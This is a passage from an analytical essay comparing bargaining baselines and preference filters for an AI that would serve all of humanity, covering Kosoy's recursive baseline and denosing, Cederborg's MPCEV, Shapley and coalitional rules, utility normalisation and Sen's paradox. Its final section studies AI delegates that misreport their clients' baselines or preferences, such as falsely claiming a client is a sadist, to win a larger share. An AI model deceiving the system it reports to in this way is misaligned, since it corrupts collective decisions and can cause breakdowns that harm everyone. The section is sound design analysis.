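| 10,000 | 99.4% | 50 million | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 54% | 3.7 billion | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | practically all | 1 million |

The last column is for a world where nothing worse than not existing can happen to anyone. In that world, the maximin baseline starts every hostile person from the world where everybody lives, however many hostile people there are, while the recursive baseline starts each of them from a world that the others have already made worse. The two baselines give the same result for one hostile person, but for 100,000 the recursive baseline's result is tens of thousands of times worse.

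Kosoy considered the proposal's most important advantage to be its resistance to outliers, meaning people who want everyone else to die or suffer. It resists a lone outlier very well, but with 100,000 hostile people, only one person in 80,000, almost half of the population dies under the rule.

The figures are for selfish people who don't care about each other at all. If each of them also valued every other person's life at a billionth of their own, then with 100,000 hostile people the chance of existing would rise from 54% to about 93%. If they were all altruists of the kind Kosoy described, the expected loss would be less than one life. A little goodwill from billions of people therefore offers a lot of protection, but it would be risky to count on it, since there might be more than 100,000 hostile people.

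A designer could instead take each person's lowest payoff over all smaller groups, not just those with one member missing. Every hostile person's baseline would then be the world without any hostile people, and 100,000 hostile people would cause the loss of about 100,000 selfish lives. But each altruist's baseline would fall to the world that suits the hostile people best, where nobody exists, and the expected loss among altruists would rise from less than one life to about 100,000. Kosoy's recursion both protects altruists and strengthens hostile people because, when we leave out one member of a like-minded group, the others go on bargaining for what that member wants.

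### Worlds without people, or people without a say

A commenter on Kosoy's proposal worried that it treats making people disappear as acceptable, which would be horrific if anyone applied it. Kosoy replied that this outcome is among the procedure's options, but is chosen only if enough people want it strongly enough. This is only partly reassuring, because in Kosoy's example one person's preference is enough to give everybody else a small chance of not existing.

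Imagining a world without Ada can harm her only through its effect on her bargaining position. Not existing becomes her fallback, so if she is selfish, almost any life counts as a gain. The same fallback also guarantees that a selfish person never ends up with a life worse than not existing, because their payoff is 0 in every world that leaves them out, and bargaining can't push them below their baseline in the other worlds.

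Kosoy later suggested a version that doesn't need imaginary worlds with people missing. To leave Ada out, the AI would optimise for everyone else's preferences and ignore hers. In a setting where people act for themselves, everybody would coordinate to serve the others' preferences, after discarding any outcome that gives someone less than their maximin payoff. Kosoy acknowledged that some people's baselines could be worse than death because of other people's hostile preferences.

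A case with two people shows how bad this can be. Victor's life can be worth anything from 1 (a good life) to −100 (the worst the AI could do to him). His enemy cares only about minimizing that number.

| When the AI leaves Victor out | Victor's baseline | Victor gets |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't exist | 0 | 0.5 |
| He exists, but his wishes don't count | −100 | −49.5 |

In both rows, his enemy's baseline is the world where Victor lives well. The bargain is halfway between the two baselines, which in the second row is far worse than death.

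With 1,000 ordinary people and one hater, the version without missing people gives exactly the same result as the maximin baseline, which Kosoy had rejected, with a total loss of about 101 units. One hater is enough to produce this result because leaving out any of the 1,000 lets the AI torment that person for the hater's benefit, and nobody else in the example minds.

Other people's indifference may endanger Victor even if nobody hates him. If nobody else cares what happens to him, outcomes where he suffers are as good for them as outcomes where he doesn't, and the tie-breaking rule picks the one that is worst for him. In practice, tormenting him would probably take resources that the others could use, so exact ties might be rare. A designer could also change the tie-breaking rule, but would have to check that the baselines were still feasible.

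Kosoy argued that this version still resists threats, because it gives nobody an incentive to harm people. That seems right for threats made as a tactic, since being able to hurt Victor gains you nothing by itself, but someone who sincerely wants to hurt him does gain. Kosoy was dissatisfied with the version as a general theory of cooperation, because a maximin payoff is a very weak guarantee with more than two players. Kosoy wondered whether a guarantee for coalitions would work better.

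Game theorists face a similar difficulty when they remove a player from a game. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, study games where a group's payoff depends on how outsiders organise themselves. Suppose a game has four players, and we want to know what player 1 would get without player 4 if players 2 and 3 worked together. The original game gives player 1's payoff only when player 4 is present, either alone or together with players 2 and 3. Casajus and colleagues average these two payoffs, weighting the first by one third and the second by two thirds.

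A removed player therefore "casts a shadow" on the smaller game. If we remove one of four competing firms in this way, the result differs from a market that only ever had three. For Kosoy's baseline, the designer likewise has to decide whether a world without Ada is one where she was never born, has just vanished, or lives on without a say, because her parents and business partners would fare differently in each.

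### Too many groups to solve

To find the baselines for the whole population, the AI needs the best outcome for every group with one person missing. Each of those depends on the groups with two people missing, and so on down to single individuals. A group of n people contains 2ⁿ − 1 subgroups, including itself, and each one is a separate bargaining problem. That comes to more than 8 billion problems for 33 people, and for 8 billion people the number of problems has about 2.4 billion digits.

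The calculation is much easier if many people are alike. With n identical selfish people and k identical hostile ones, only the number of each matters, so a short formula was enough for the table. An AI could perhaps sort humanity into a manageable number of types and solve the problem for those. But the result would depend on how it sorted people, and anyone with unusual preferences would have to trust that their type represented them.

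Vohra and Ray found a shortcut for their own recursive theory. If what one group does has no effect on the others, and lotteries between outcomes are possible, nobody has to work upwards from the smallest groups. Each subgroup's ordinary Nash bargain, calculated as if no part of the subgroup could break away, leads to the same answer. Every subgroup still needs its own calculation, but these can be done in any order. Kosoy's definition comes with no such shortcut, and it is about how people affect each other.

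### The Shapley value

The commenter who worried about disappearing people also thought the proposal resembled the Shapley value, a well-known rule for dividing what a group produces together. Imagine that people join a project one at a time in random order, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the total. A person's Shapley value is their average over all possible orders. If v(S) is what a group S can produce, and S has s members out of n, the formula is

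Shapley value of i = the sum, over all groups S without i, of s!(n − s − 1)!/n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

Both methods leave people out. The Shapley value has a property called balanced contributions: Ada loses exactly as much when Ben is removed as Ben loses when Ada is removed. Casajus and colleagues describe this as a fairness property. Together with the requirement to share out the whole total, it determines the Shapley value.

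Kosoy replied that there is a huge difference, because the Shapley value assumes that people can transfer utility to each other and the recursive baseline doesn't. The original Shapley value does assume this, but *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (2014) mentions several extensions that don't. Without the assumption, the usual conditions no longer single out one answer, so a designer would have to choose among the extensions.

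The Shapley value also differs from Kosoy's baseline in that it depends on how much worse off everyone else would be without Ada, so she gets more for being useful to them. Kosoy's baseline depends on how Ada herself would fare if she were left out, so if she is selfish, what she contributes to others doesn't count in her favor.

Suppose Ada and Ben can produce 80 units together, and 100 if Mia joins them. No other group can produce anything. Ada's payoff is 40 in the world without Mia, but 0 in the world without Ben and in the world without Ada. Her recursive baseline is therefore 0. Ben's and Mia's baselines are also 0, and each person gets a third of the 100 units.

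Under the Shapley value, Mia adds 20 units if she arrives last, which happens in a third of the possible orders, and nothing otherwise. Her share is 6.7 units, and Ada and Ben get 46.7 each. The contributions balance, in that Ada and Mia would each lose 6.7 units if the other were left out. Ada would get 40 without Mia, as would Ben, and Mia would get nothing without Ada because she and Ben can produce nothing on their own.

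An equal split looks generous to Mia. It also gives Ada and Ben a reason to leave, since they could have 40 units each without her.

### Walk-outs as limits

One way to keep Ada and Ben in the bargain is to subtract 40 from each of their payoffs, as if 40 were their baseline. The remaining 20 units would be shared equally, which happens to give the same shares as the Shapley value. But this gives them more than they need to stay.

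Vohra and Ray instead treat a group's option to leave as a limit on the bargain. A group blocks a division if it has an alternative that is better for every member. Among the divisions that no group would block, their rule picks the one with the largest product of gains over the individual baselines. A group's alternatives affect the result only if the group would otherwise leave.

Most of the conditions behind this rule are Nash's, adapted to groups. The new one concerns a choice between two divisions that nobody would block. If the rule picks one of them, there must be some way to scale up everybody's payoffs in both, while keeping the groups' outside options unchanged, so that the rule still picks it. Together with the other conditions, this rules out subtracting what groups could get by leaving.

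For Ada, Ben and Mia, an equal split fails because Ada and Ben would both gain by leaving. Giving one of them 40 units is enough to fix this, because that person then gains nothing by leaving. The other two people split the remaining 60 units equally.

| Method | Ada | Ben | Mia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's recursive baseline | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Vohra and Ray | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Compte and Jehiel | 40 | 40 | 20 |
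| Shapley value | 46.7 | 46.7 | 6.7 |

The other rule in the table comes from *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010). It also maximises a product, but lets a group that leaves divide what it gets however it likes. Ada and Ben could then reject 40 and 30 by leaving and taking, say, 45 and 35. Preventing every such deal requires giving them at least 80 units in total. Vohra and Ray's rule counts only threats that the group would carry out if it followed the same rule, and Ada and Ben would then split their 80 units equally.

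Their rule could just as well give Ben the 40 units and Ada 30. The two are in identical positions, so it seems unfair to favour either. A coin toss doesn't solve this, because each would expect 35 units on average before the toss, and both would prefer to leave with 40.

This approach may ease the dilemma over powerful parties that could act alone. Suppose Ada could get 60 of the 100 units without Ben. If the designer subtracts the 60 as a baseline and splits the remaining 40 equally, Ada gets 80 and Ben gets 20. If the 60 is only a minimum for Ada, she gets 60, which is just enough to keep her in the deal, and Ben gets 40.

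For individuals, however, this requires the designer to defend a distinction between disagreement payoffs and individual threats. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) defines a person's disagreement payoff as what they get if nobody forms any arrangement, and an individual threat as what they can get by going off alone. If a designer insists that the two are the same, Nash's condition on rescaling utilities requires subtracting them. Kosoy's recursive baseline could supply the disagreement payoffs, and real opportunities to leave could serve as limits. In the three-person case, the recursive baselines are all zero, so this combination gives the same 40, 30 and 30 as Ray and Vohra's rule.

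Limits can still produce very unequal results. Vohra and Ray model three identical firms in a research race, where working together makes research much more productive. If this effect is strong enough, any two firms can expect more than two thirds of the prize's value by teaming up against the third. All three can still agree to work together, but only with unequal shares. With more firms, the main threats come from groups just large enough to form a majority.

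The same could happen to humanity. Suppose the AI can produce an average of 100 units per person, and any 51% of people could take control of it and share everything among themselves, getting 196 units each. To prevent every group of this size from leaving, about 49% of people must already have 196 units each. The other 51% are left with about 8 units each, and the rule doesn't determine who they are. From Kosoy's baseline, everybody would get 100, but any 51% could nearly double their share by taking over the AI.

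## Changing which preferences count instead of the baseline

Kosoy's recursive baseline still lets 100,000 hostile people do enormous damage, because their delegates represent hostile preferences as faithfully as any others. A designer could keep the baseline and change the preferences that go into the bargain, or replace bargaining with a sum of everyone's utilities, which needs no baseline.

### Adding up rescaled utilities

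A sum needs a common unit instead. Without one, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out, the outcome favours whoever's utilities are scaled up the most. The economist John Harsanyi's method adds up utilities that reflect people's attitudes to risk. Relative utilitarianism first rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the Nash product into a sum too. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), Caradonna and Raines prove that these methods differ only in the common unit they use, and that choosing a unit takes further economic or moral argument.

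A designer who simply announces the weights in a sum may also be choosing a baseline without saying so. Treutlein notes that once you have picked a bargaining outcome, you can work backwards to weights that give that outcome the largest weighted sum.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) argues against range normalisation, which scales everyone's preferences from 0 to 1 and so sounds like one person, one vote. Its counterexample applies the method to moral theories. Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the second theory as those ten billion lives are on the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family.

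The same thing can happen with people. Suppose Intef cares only about which temple gets rebuilt, and for everyone else the worst possible fate is a trillion times as bad as a good future is good. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good future scores only about a trillionth higher than nothing for each of them. Across eight billion people, those differences add up to 0.008, while Intef's temple scores 1. If the two conflicted, the temple would outweigh everyone else's good future by 125 to 1.

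MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a person's scores are spread across all the options. Someone who is indifferent between all options has no influence on the sum, and a set of scores has more influence the further it is from indifference. With ordinary geometric distance, that influence is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A second argument, based on the expected gain to each theory from a slightly larger weight, also supports variance.

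### The person who wants exactly one thing

Giving everyone's preferences equal variance still lets Bob, who values exactly one option out of K, outweigh everyone else if K is large enough. If his favourite scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is about 1/√K, and dividing by it raises the favourite's score to about √K. With K = 10²², that is 100 billion points, while 8 billion other people could lose a total of 16 billion.

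MacAskill and colleagues consider two other measures of spread, the average distance from the median option (MADAM) and the average difference between two options picked at random (MD). Cederborg notes that Bob also wins under these, and the arithmetic shows that he wins far more easily.

| What is equal for everyone | Bob's peak when K = 10²² | Options Bob needs to outweigh 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
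| Range | 2 | He never does |
| Variance | 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| MADAM | 10²² | 16 billion |
| MD | 5 × 10²¹ | 32 billion |

The number of options grows quickly when the choice is between successor AIs. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a family of designs in which each person's delegate gets between 0 and 10²⁰ votes, so there are about 10⁴⁰ designs for just two people. Steve, an ordinary person, would consider a great many of these designs close to ideal and a great many others close to the worst possible, so his scores stay small.

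Probably nobody is as single-minded as Bob, but the method gives extra weight to anyone who comes close. If the options include every way that 68 coins could land, someone who wants heretics punished and the coins to land in one exact pattern, and who considers any other outcome worthless, is picky enough to outweigh humanity. The same person would not outweigh humanity if they didn't care how the coins landed.

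A coarser list of options would help. With only 1,000 broad options, Bob's peak is about 32, which is harmless. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the method needs a measure of how much each option counts, and suggest using the decision-maker's prior probabilities. But eight billion people have no shared prior, so the designer would have to supply one. That choice could matter as much as the choice of baseline, and it would be harder for the public to understand.

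### Bargaining twice

Kosoy's repair keeps the bargaining but removes nosy preferences from its first round. It came in reply to Wei Dai's question about a large bloc that wants to punish someone. Kosoy splits an outcome into the experiences of each person alive when the AI starts up, written x₁ to xₙ, and everything else that people care about but nobody can observe directly, written y. The "denosing operator" Dᵢ then changes person i's utility function u as follows:

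(Dᵢu)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum, over all x′, of u(xᵢ, x′, y)

Here x₋ᵢ stands for the experiences that everyone else really has, and x′ for any others they might have had. In words, person i judges each outcome as if everyone else's experiences were exactly what i would like them to be. Their real experiences no longer affect the score. The procedure has two rounds:

1. The delegates bargain over the denosed utilities, with everyone's death as the baseline.
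2. The designer works out what the result is worth to each person by their real utilities. These values become the baseline for a second bargain, over the real utilities, which decides what the AI does.

Suppose Ada and Ben have 100 units of food to divide, and death is worth 0 to both. Ada's religion is again worth 5 units to her, and Ben minds it as much as losing 20 units. In the first round, Ben's delegate imagines that Ada has given up her religion, so the delegate has no reason to bargain over it. Ada keeps her religion and gets 47.5 units of food, and Ben gets 52.5. Each gains 52.5 by the denosed utilities.

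Ben's real utility, though, is only 52.5 − 20 = 32.5, so the second round starts from (52.5, 32.5). If Ada gives up her religion, the total rises from 85 to 100, and they split the extra 15 equally. She ends up with 60 units of food and Ben with 40.

A single round over the real utilities would have given them 50 each, with no religion. Ada would have given up something she valued for nothing in return. Bargaining twice makes Ben give up 12.5 units, the same amount he gave up when a boundary protected her religion at home.

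| Ben minds the religion as much as losing | Ada keeps it | Ada's food after one round | Ada's food after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | Yes | 46 | 47.5 |
| 20 units | No | 50 | 60 |
| 50 units | No | 50 | 75 |

The more Ben hates someone's private life, the more he now loses. Victor also does much better. In a single round of Nash bargaining from the extinction baseline, ten million mild haters left him with 1% of his good life. In the first round here, their delegates imagine him suffering as much as they like, so they leave him alone and he gets his whole good life. That life becomes his baseline for the second round, so his enemies can't take any of it unless they offer him something he prefers.

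Ben can still make trades that benefit both sides. If Ada's and Ben's private worlds each contained something that the other found revolting but the owner hardly valued, they would agree to remove both in the second round. This is an advantage over simply deleting nosy preferences.

The weakness of denosing is that it leaves preferences about y in place. Intef and Ahmose disagree about the stones of a temple, which aren't part of anyone's experience, so denosing doesn't affect their disagreement. In one version of Cederborg's example, the alternative is a misaligned AI that kills everyone and destroys the stones. Both men regard that as the kind of accident they would prefer to the wrong temple. The extinction baseline therefore gives each of them a veto even after denosing.

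For outliers like these, Kosoy suggested "amplified denosing", which lets a person's delegate imagine that y is ideal as well. Joe Collman pointed out that this can't apply to everybody, because then nothing would determine y. Somebody still has to decide who the outliers are, although outliers now lose part of their influence instead of being excluded from the negotiation.

### People inside other people's experiences

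Collman's main objection was that one person's experience can contain another person. Suppose Victor's enemy wants to experience, in every detail, what it is like for Victor to suffer. An AI might have to run a suffering copy of Victor to provide this. The copy's experience would then be part of the enemy's own xᵢ, so denosing would not remove the enemy's preference for it.

If the enemy's delegate can decide what happens to the copy of Victor, the first round produces a copy that suffers, and Victor's horror at this is already part of the baseline for the second round. He can stop the suffering only by making concessions to his enemy. If the copy counts as a separate person, the enemy imagines the copy suffering while the copy actually gets whatever Victor wants. Collman's example is someone who wants to experience Hitler's suffering and is made to experience Hitler's wildest fantasies coming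 true.

A ban on copies may not be enough. Collman doubted that anyone could draw the line in a principled way, because a person may want to turn into a suffering Victor, or to make ten billion clones of themselves and have them all turn into him. Minds might also merge one day, making today's people parts of a larger mind.

Kosoy replied that a rigorous answer would probably need infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory in which what exists depends on which computations the universe runs. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic that a denosing operator in that theory could put the running of other people's minds out of scope. The enemy's delegate could then interpret almost anything as a simulation of Victor suffering, so almost any experience would satisfy the enemy's wish. On merged minds, Kosoy answered that only people alive at the launch are parties to the bargain, whatever they later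 become.

Collman wasn't sure this would work if the enemy described the wish indirectly, as a wish to see Victor suffer with strong evidence that it really was Victor. The theory also could never rule out that every possible computation was running, which made it hard to express the wish that some experience should not happen. Kosoy said that this raised bigger problems than Collman's. Ogren (2025) has since removed that restriction in *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*. A denosing operator that handles copies would be a further step, and Kosoy's exchange with Collman offers only a hope that one exists.

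Denosing also protects only the parties to the bargain. Wei Dai asked whether people would use their private worlds to simulate many low-status people to lord it over. Kosoy conceded that they could and that this could be bad, though still better than everyone dying.

### A say over preferences about yourself

Cederborg's repair, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, keeps the delegates and the pretended lottery of PCEV but filters the preferences that the delegates represent. Cederborg calls the result MPCEV, for "modified PCEV". If a preference is about Steve, it counts only if

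- it is a form of concern for Steve's well-being, or
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same goes for everyone else. The fanatics' desire for the AI to hurt heretics doesn't count, because it isn't concern for the heretics' well-being and the heretics don't approve of it. The fanatics' delegates therefore stop voting for the maximum punishment, so the heretics have no reason to accept a lesser one.

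The lottery still rewards greed. In the example of the sadist and four other people sharing 20 slices of cake, the filter removes the wish to spank anyone but not the wish to eat the whole cake, because that wish isn't about other people. The sadist gets 7.2 slices instead of 12, and the others get 3.2 each instead of two. This is better for them, but still less than the four slices each they would get by going home.

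In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg turns the idea into a general condition called "Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence" (SPADI). An AI meets it if each person has meaningful influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. Cederborg considers this necessary for safety but far from sufficient. It is necessary because what matters most to Steve is whether a clever AI ever comes to want to hurt him.

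Cederborg also argues that no AI can meet SPADI and still do what a group wants. In the example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else would like him to stop being the kind of person who does. The AI could change him without side effects. Nobody values autonomy for its own sake, and everyone agrees that the group as a whole wants him changed. An AI that does what the group wants would therefore change Dave, which would violate SPADI.

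The proof works because Cederborg assumes the group has no reason to leave Dave alone. It shows that majority preference alone won't protect him. But a designer who wants an AI to serve everybody can accept that the AI won't always do what the group wants, much as constitutions limit what a majority may do.

A commenter proposed a narrower filter that would delete only "utility inverting" preferences. Wanting Dave to stop cracking his knuckles would still count, but wanting him to suffer would not. If Gregg merely likes the sight of burning heretics, the AI could show him simulated ones in augmented reality.

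Cederborg replied with the example of George, who wants all heretics put in whatever situation would make him feel the most regret. His wish isn't defined in terms of suffering or anyone else's utility, so the narrower filter would let it through. An illusion wouldn't satisfy him, because he cares about what happens to the heretics, not about what he believes. Cederborg thinks any list of forbidden motives will have gaps like this, and that it is safer to ask whom a preference concerns. George's wish is plainly about the heretics, so MPCEV would ignore it unless the heretics approved.

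The idea could also fix davidad's requirement that every plan be a Pareto improvement. Cederborg suggests treating that requirement as trillions of separate constraints, many of which are one person's demands about another. Under this proposal, Steve would have a say over the constraints that refer only to him. Gregg could then no longer veto a good life for Carol. Intef and Ahmose could still block every plan, because their demands don't refer to anyone.

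### Which preferences are about Steve?

Cederborg leaves the key terms to common sense and says the rule works on essentially any ordinary reading of them. That may well be true for the fanatics, but other cases are less clear, because a utility function gives a single number to each whole outcome and isn't divided into parts about different people.

Suppose Ben wants to have more food than Ada, so his utility is b − a, where b is his food and a is hers. If they are dividing 100 units, then a = 100 − b, so his utility is 2b − 100 and he ranks every split exactly as someone who just wants food would. To tell whether Ben is spiteful or just wants food, the AI needs to know how he feels about outcomes other than these splits, such as ten of Ada's units being destroyed.

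People can also want the same thing for reasons that the rule treats differently. If Ada plays the trumpet at 3 a.m., Ben's wish that she stop is about her, and she may not approve of the AI counting it. But his wish to sleep is about himself, so it counts. This seems right, and the victims of a violent criminal could likewise ask for safety but not for revenge. However, Gregg can say that he objects to living under an unethical AI, and that an AI is unethical if it spares heretics. As worded, that is a preference about the AI. The rule protects Carol only if whoever applies it recognizes that Gregg's demand is actually about her.

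Preferences about other people's well-being raise a similar problem. A believer who thinks that heretics face eternal torment may sincerely want the AI to convert them by force for their own good. If the believer decides what counts as concern, the rule counts this preference without requiring the heretics' approval. It would also count the preferences of eight billion people who wanted to stop Dave from cracking his knuckles because they had come to believe it was bad for his joints.

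If Steve decides what is good for him, the rule excludes forced conversion, but the well-being condition then adds little to the approval condition. A designer could instead set one standard of well-being for everyone, as davidad's list does in part, but that would overrule both Steve and the believer. For adults, the person's own judgement looks like the safest of these options, because the rule is meant to protect people from what others want for them.

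### Children, animals and people who don't exist yet

Babies can't approve of anything, so for them the rule depends heavily on the condition about well-being. Parents' concern for their babies counts, as most of us would want. If the AI instead asks what the child would approve of as an adult, the answer depends on how the child is raised. A heretic's baby raised by Gregg might grow up to approve of everything Gregg wants.

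Animals are worse off because Cederborg applies the rule only to people in the group whose preferences the AI uses. A wish for pigs to suffer therefore counts as fully as a wish for them to thrive. A designer could count people's concern for pigs and ignore cruelty towards them, but would still have to decide how to treat the preferences of someone who likes pork but bears pigs no ill will.

The largest gap concerns minds that the AI could create. Suppose the eight fanatics lose interest in living heretics and want the AI to fill the universe with new minds in torment. This wish counts because it isn't about any living person. If everyone else finds the prospect a trillion times as bad as a good future is good, a one-in-a-billion chance of it gives each of them an expected loss equal to the value of 1,000 good futures, as much as the heretics stood to lose under PCEV. The fanatics regain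 their leverage because other people have compassion for the new minds.

Extending the rule to possible people would close this gap, but it isn't obvious how to ask them. An AI could create minds that approve of any treatment. Asking only those who will exist anyway doesn't work either, because who will exist depends on the bargain. Simply banning the creation of minds that suffer may be better, although the designer would then be imposing one more rule instead of leaving the matter to the delegates.

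### Sen's paradox

In his comments, Cederborg mentions a theorem about nosy preferences that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen's "minimal liberalism" requires that at least two people each have some personal matter that their own preference decides. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) gives the colour of a person's wallpaper as an example. Sen proved that no method of social choice can guarantee this for every possible combination of preferences while also respecting the Pareto principle, which forbids choosing one option if everyone prefers another.

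Sen's own example has two men, a prude and a lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The lewd would most like the prude to have to read it, and would next prefer to read it himself. The numbers here are only illustrative:

| Who reads the book | Worth to the prude | Worth to the lewd |
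|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 0 |
| The prude | 1 | 2 |
| The lewd | 0 | 1 |

If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, the lewd man reads it and the prude doesn't. Both would rather that the prude read it instead, but choosing that outcome overrides the prude's right not to read it.

Suppose neither man's wish about the other counts as concern for the other's well-being, and neither approves of the other's wish. MPCEV then ignores both wishes and lets the lewd read the book, which leaves each man 1 unit worse off than if the prude read it. Kosoy's procedure reaches the same outcome in its first round, then starts a second round from those payoffs, 0 for the prude and 1 for the lewd. In the second round, the prude trades away his right not to read and reads the book, which raises the payoffs to 1 and 2.

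This seems a good answer to Sen, since nobody loses a right without getting something they prefer. But the prude then reads a book he hates because the lewd man enjoys the thought of it, and anyone who finds that perverse has a reason to leave the wishes out entirely. Cederborg's approval condition might allow the same trade if each man could approve provided the other did.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers. Mishra concludes that no democratic version of this training can respect everyone's private preferences, and recommends building models for narrower groups of users. The theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it shows only that some combinations of preferences produce a conflict. In Sen's example, the conflict would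 disappear if neither man cared what the other read. Narrower groups therefore help only if their members care less about each other's private choices.

### Excluding antisocial preferences

Harsanyi's utilitarianism adds up people's preferences, but in a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour he argued that preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice should have no weight. In his view, utilitarians count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. He held that someone with hostile preferences remains a member of the moral community, but that the hostile part of their personality should be excluded.

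This is the best principled defence of Cederborg's filter. It also explains why the filter doesn't simply rig the bargain against Gregg, whose wishes about his own life still count in full.

Critics often object that Harsanyi brings in a moral judgement that his theory was supposed to derive from preferences. A sadist's pleasure is as real as anyone else's, and a utilitarian who refuses to count it seems to be relying on some other standard. This objection has some force against a theory that claims to need only preferences, but it matters less to a designer, who has to make moral judgements anyway to choose a baseline. Counting the pleasure and trusting the victims' pain to outweigh it is also risky because, as the example of the fanatics shows, a bargain can give hostile wishes influence far out of proportion to the number of people who hold them.

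It is harder to say where hostility begins. If Ada has 90 units and Ben has 10, his wish that she had less may be envy, or it may be a fair complaint about the division. He might want equality even if it brought him nothing. A filter that disregards every wish about Ada that she doesn't approve of would also disregard a fair complaint, so rich people could keep objections to their wealth out of the bargain by withholding their approval. Ben's wish for more food would still count, which gives him some protection, but his wish for equality as a matter of principle would not.

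The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting any preferences about what other people get, even friendly ones, because popular people then count more than once. Suppose a famous singer and an unknown neighbour have one unit to divide, and each of the singer's ten million fans would gain a hundred-thousandth of a good life if the singer got all of it. With baselines of zero, Nash bargaining gives the neighbour 1%, as little as Victor got when ten million people mildly hated him, even though nobody here wishes the neighbour harm.

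MPCEV wouldn't correct this, because the fans' preference is concern for the singer's well-being. Denosing would, because in the first round the fans' delegates imagine that the singer is already happy. The singer and the neighbour therefore get half each, and the second round can't push the neighbour below that half. But a perfectly selfless person has little to ask for in the first round, apart from anything they care about in y.

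Neither filter changes what people want. Gregg will still judge the result by his real preferences, and he may consider it worse than having no AI. The project can go ahead without him if he is one believer among billions, but if he leads a government that could build its own AI, the project may lose his cooperation by leaving out the preferences he cares about most.

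## AI delegates that misstate what their clients would accept

Filtering preferences works only if the delegates report them truthfully. Kosoy didn't expect truthful reports by default, because people who know that their answers affect their share have a reason to lie. Kosoy's partial remedy was to give every user a virtual "AI lawyer", which tells the bargaining system whatever serves its client best. Clients then have no reason to lie to their lawyers, and people who are good at manipulating the system gain no advantage. The lawyers can still lie to the system, so Kosoy accepted that the result would differ from what the bargaining rule would produce from everybody's true preferences.

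Building delegates that can't lie would give clients a reason to lie to their delegates. Habermolt, the platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, has this weakness. Its founders, Low and Duys, warn in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that users could try to pull the outcome their way by pushing their agents towards more extreme positions or sending in several agents.

### How overstating a baseline pays

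Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing 100 units, and each would get nothing without a deal. The system can't check these baselines, so it applies Nash bargaining to the ones their AI delegates report.

| Ada's lawyer claims | Ben's lawyer claims | Ada gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Ada gains half a unit for each extra unit her lawyer claims, as long as the two lawyers' claims total no more than 100. Ben's lawyer has the same incentive. If both claim 60, no division satisfies them, and Ada and Ben lose the 100 units they could have shared.

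The temptation to overstate the minimum a client would accept grows with the number of people. When eight billion people share the surplus equally, raising the claimed minimum by one unit reduces the client's share of the surplus by only an eight-billionth of a unit, so the client gains almost the whole unit. If the average claimed minimum exceeds the average amount available, nobody gets a deal.

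Delegates can also lie about their clients' preferences. Under the random-dictator baseline, a greedy person sharing a cake with four others got 7.2 of the 20 slices, while a sadist got 12. If the system accepts claims without checking them, the greedy person's delegate has an incentive to claim that the client is a sadist. If all five delegates do this, everyone's baseline falls to −10 and each person gets four slices. The lies give no one an advantage, and a deal is still possible because claiming to be a sadist lowers other people's baselines. Pretending to have a good alternative instead shrinks the set of acceptable deals.

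### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai pointed out that delegates would lie even if the baseline were everyone's death. A delegate can falsely claim that its client would rather die than accept certain outcomes. If the system believes the claim, it rules out those outcomes and may choose one the client likes better. But if enough delegates do this, no acceptable outcome remains and everyone dies. In equilibrium, each delegate lies up to the point where the added risk of breakdown cancels the gain, so the chance that everyone dies can't be zero.

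Wei Dai compared this to an AI race or a tragedy of the commons, because each lawyer counts only its own client's loss from a breakdown. Suppose each of eight billion lawyers adds an independent one-in-a-billion risk of a breakdown. No client would worry about a risk that small, but the talks would have only about a 0.03% chance of avoiding a breakdown.

The argument depends on the lawyers being uncertain about each other. If Ada's lawyer knew for certain that Ben's would claim 40, it could claim 60 and stop there. With private information, breakdowns are hard to avoid. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, cite a 1983 result by Chatterjee and Samuelson that buyers understate what they would pay and sellers overstate what they would accept. The same model applies to Ada and Ben. Suppose each true baseline is equally likely to be anything from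 0 to 100, and each lawyer knows only its own client's. Honest lawyers would agree whenever the baselines add up to at most 100, which happens half the time. In one equilibrium, a lawyer whose client could still gain from a deal claims

25 + ⅔ × the true baseline

The delegates then agree only if the true baselines add up to at most 75, which happens about 28% of the time. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the total gains, because the deals they miss offer the smallest gains.

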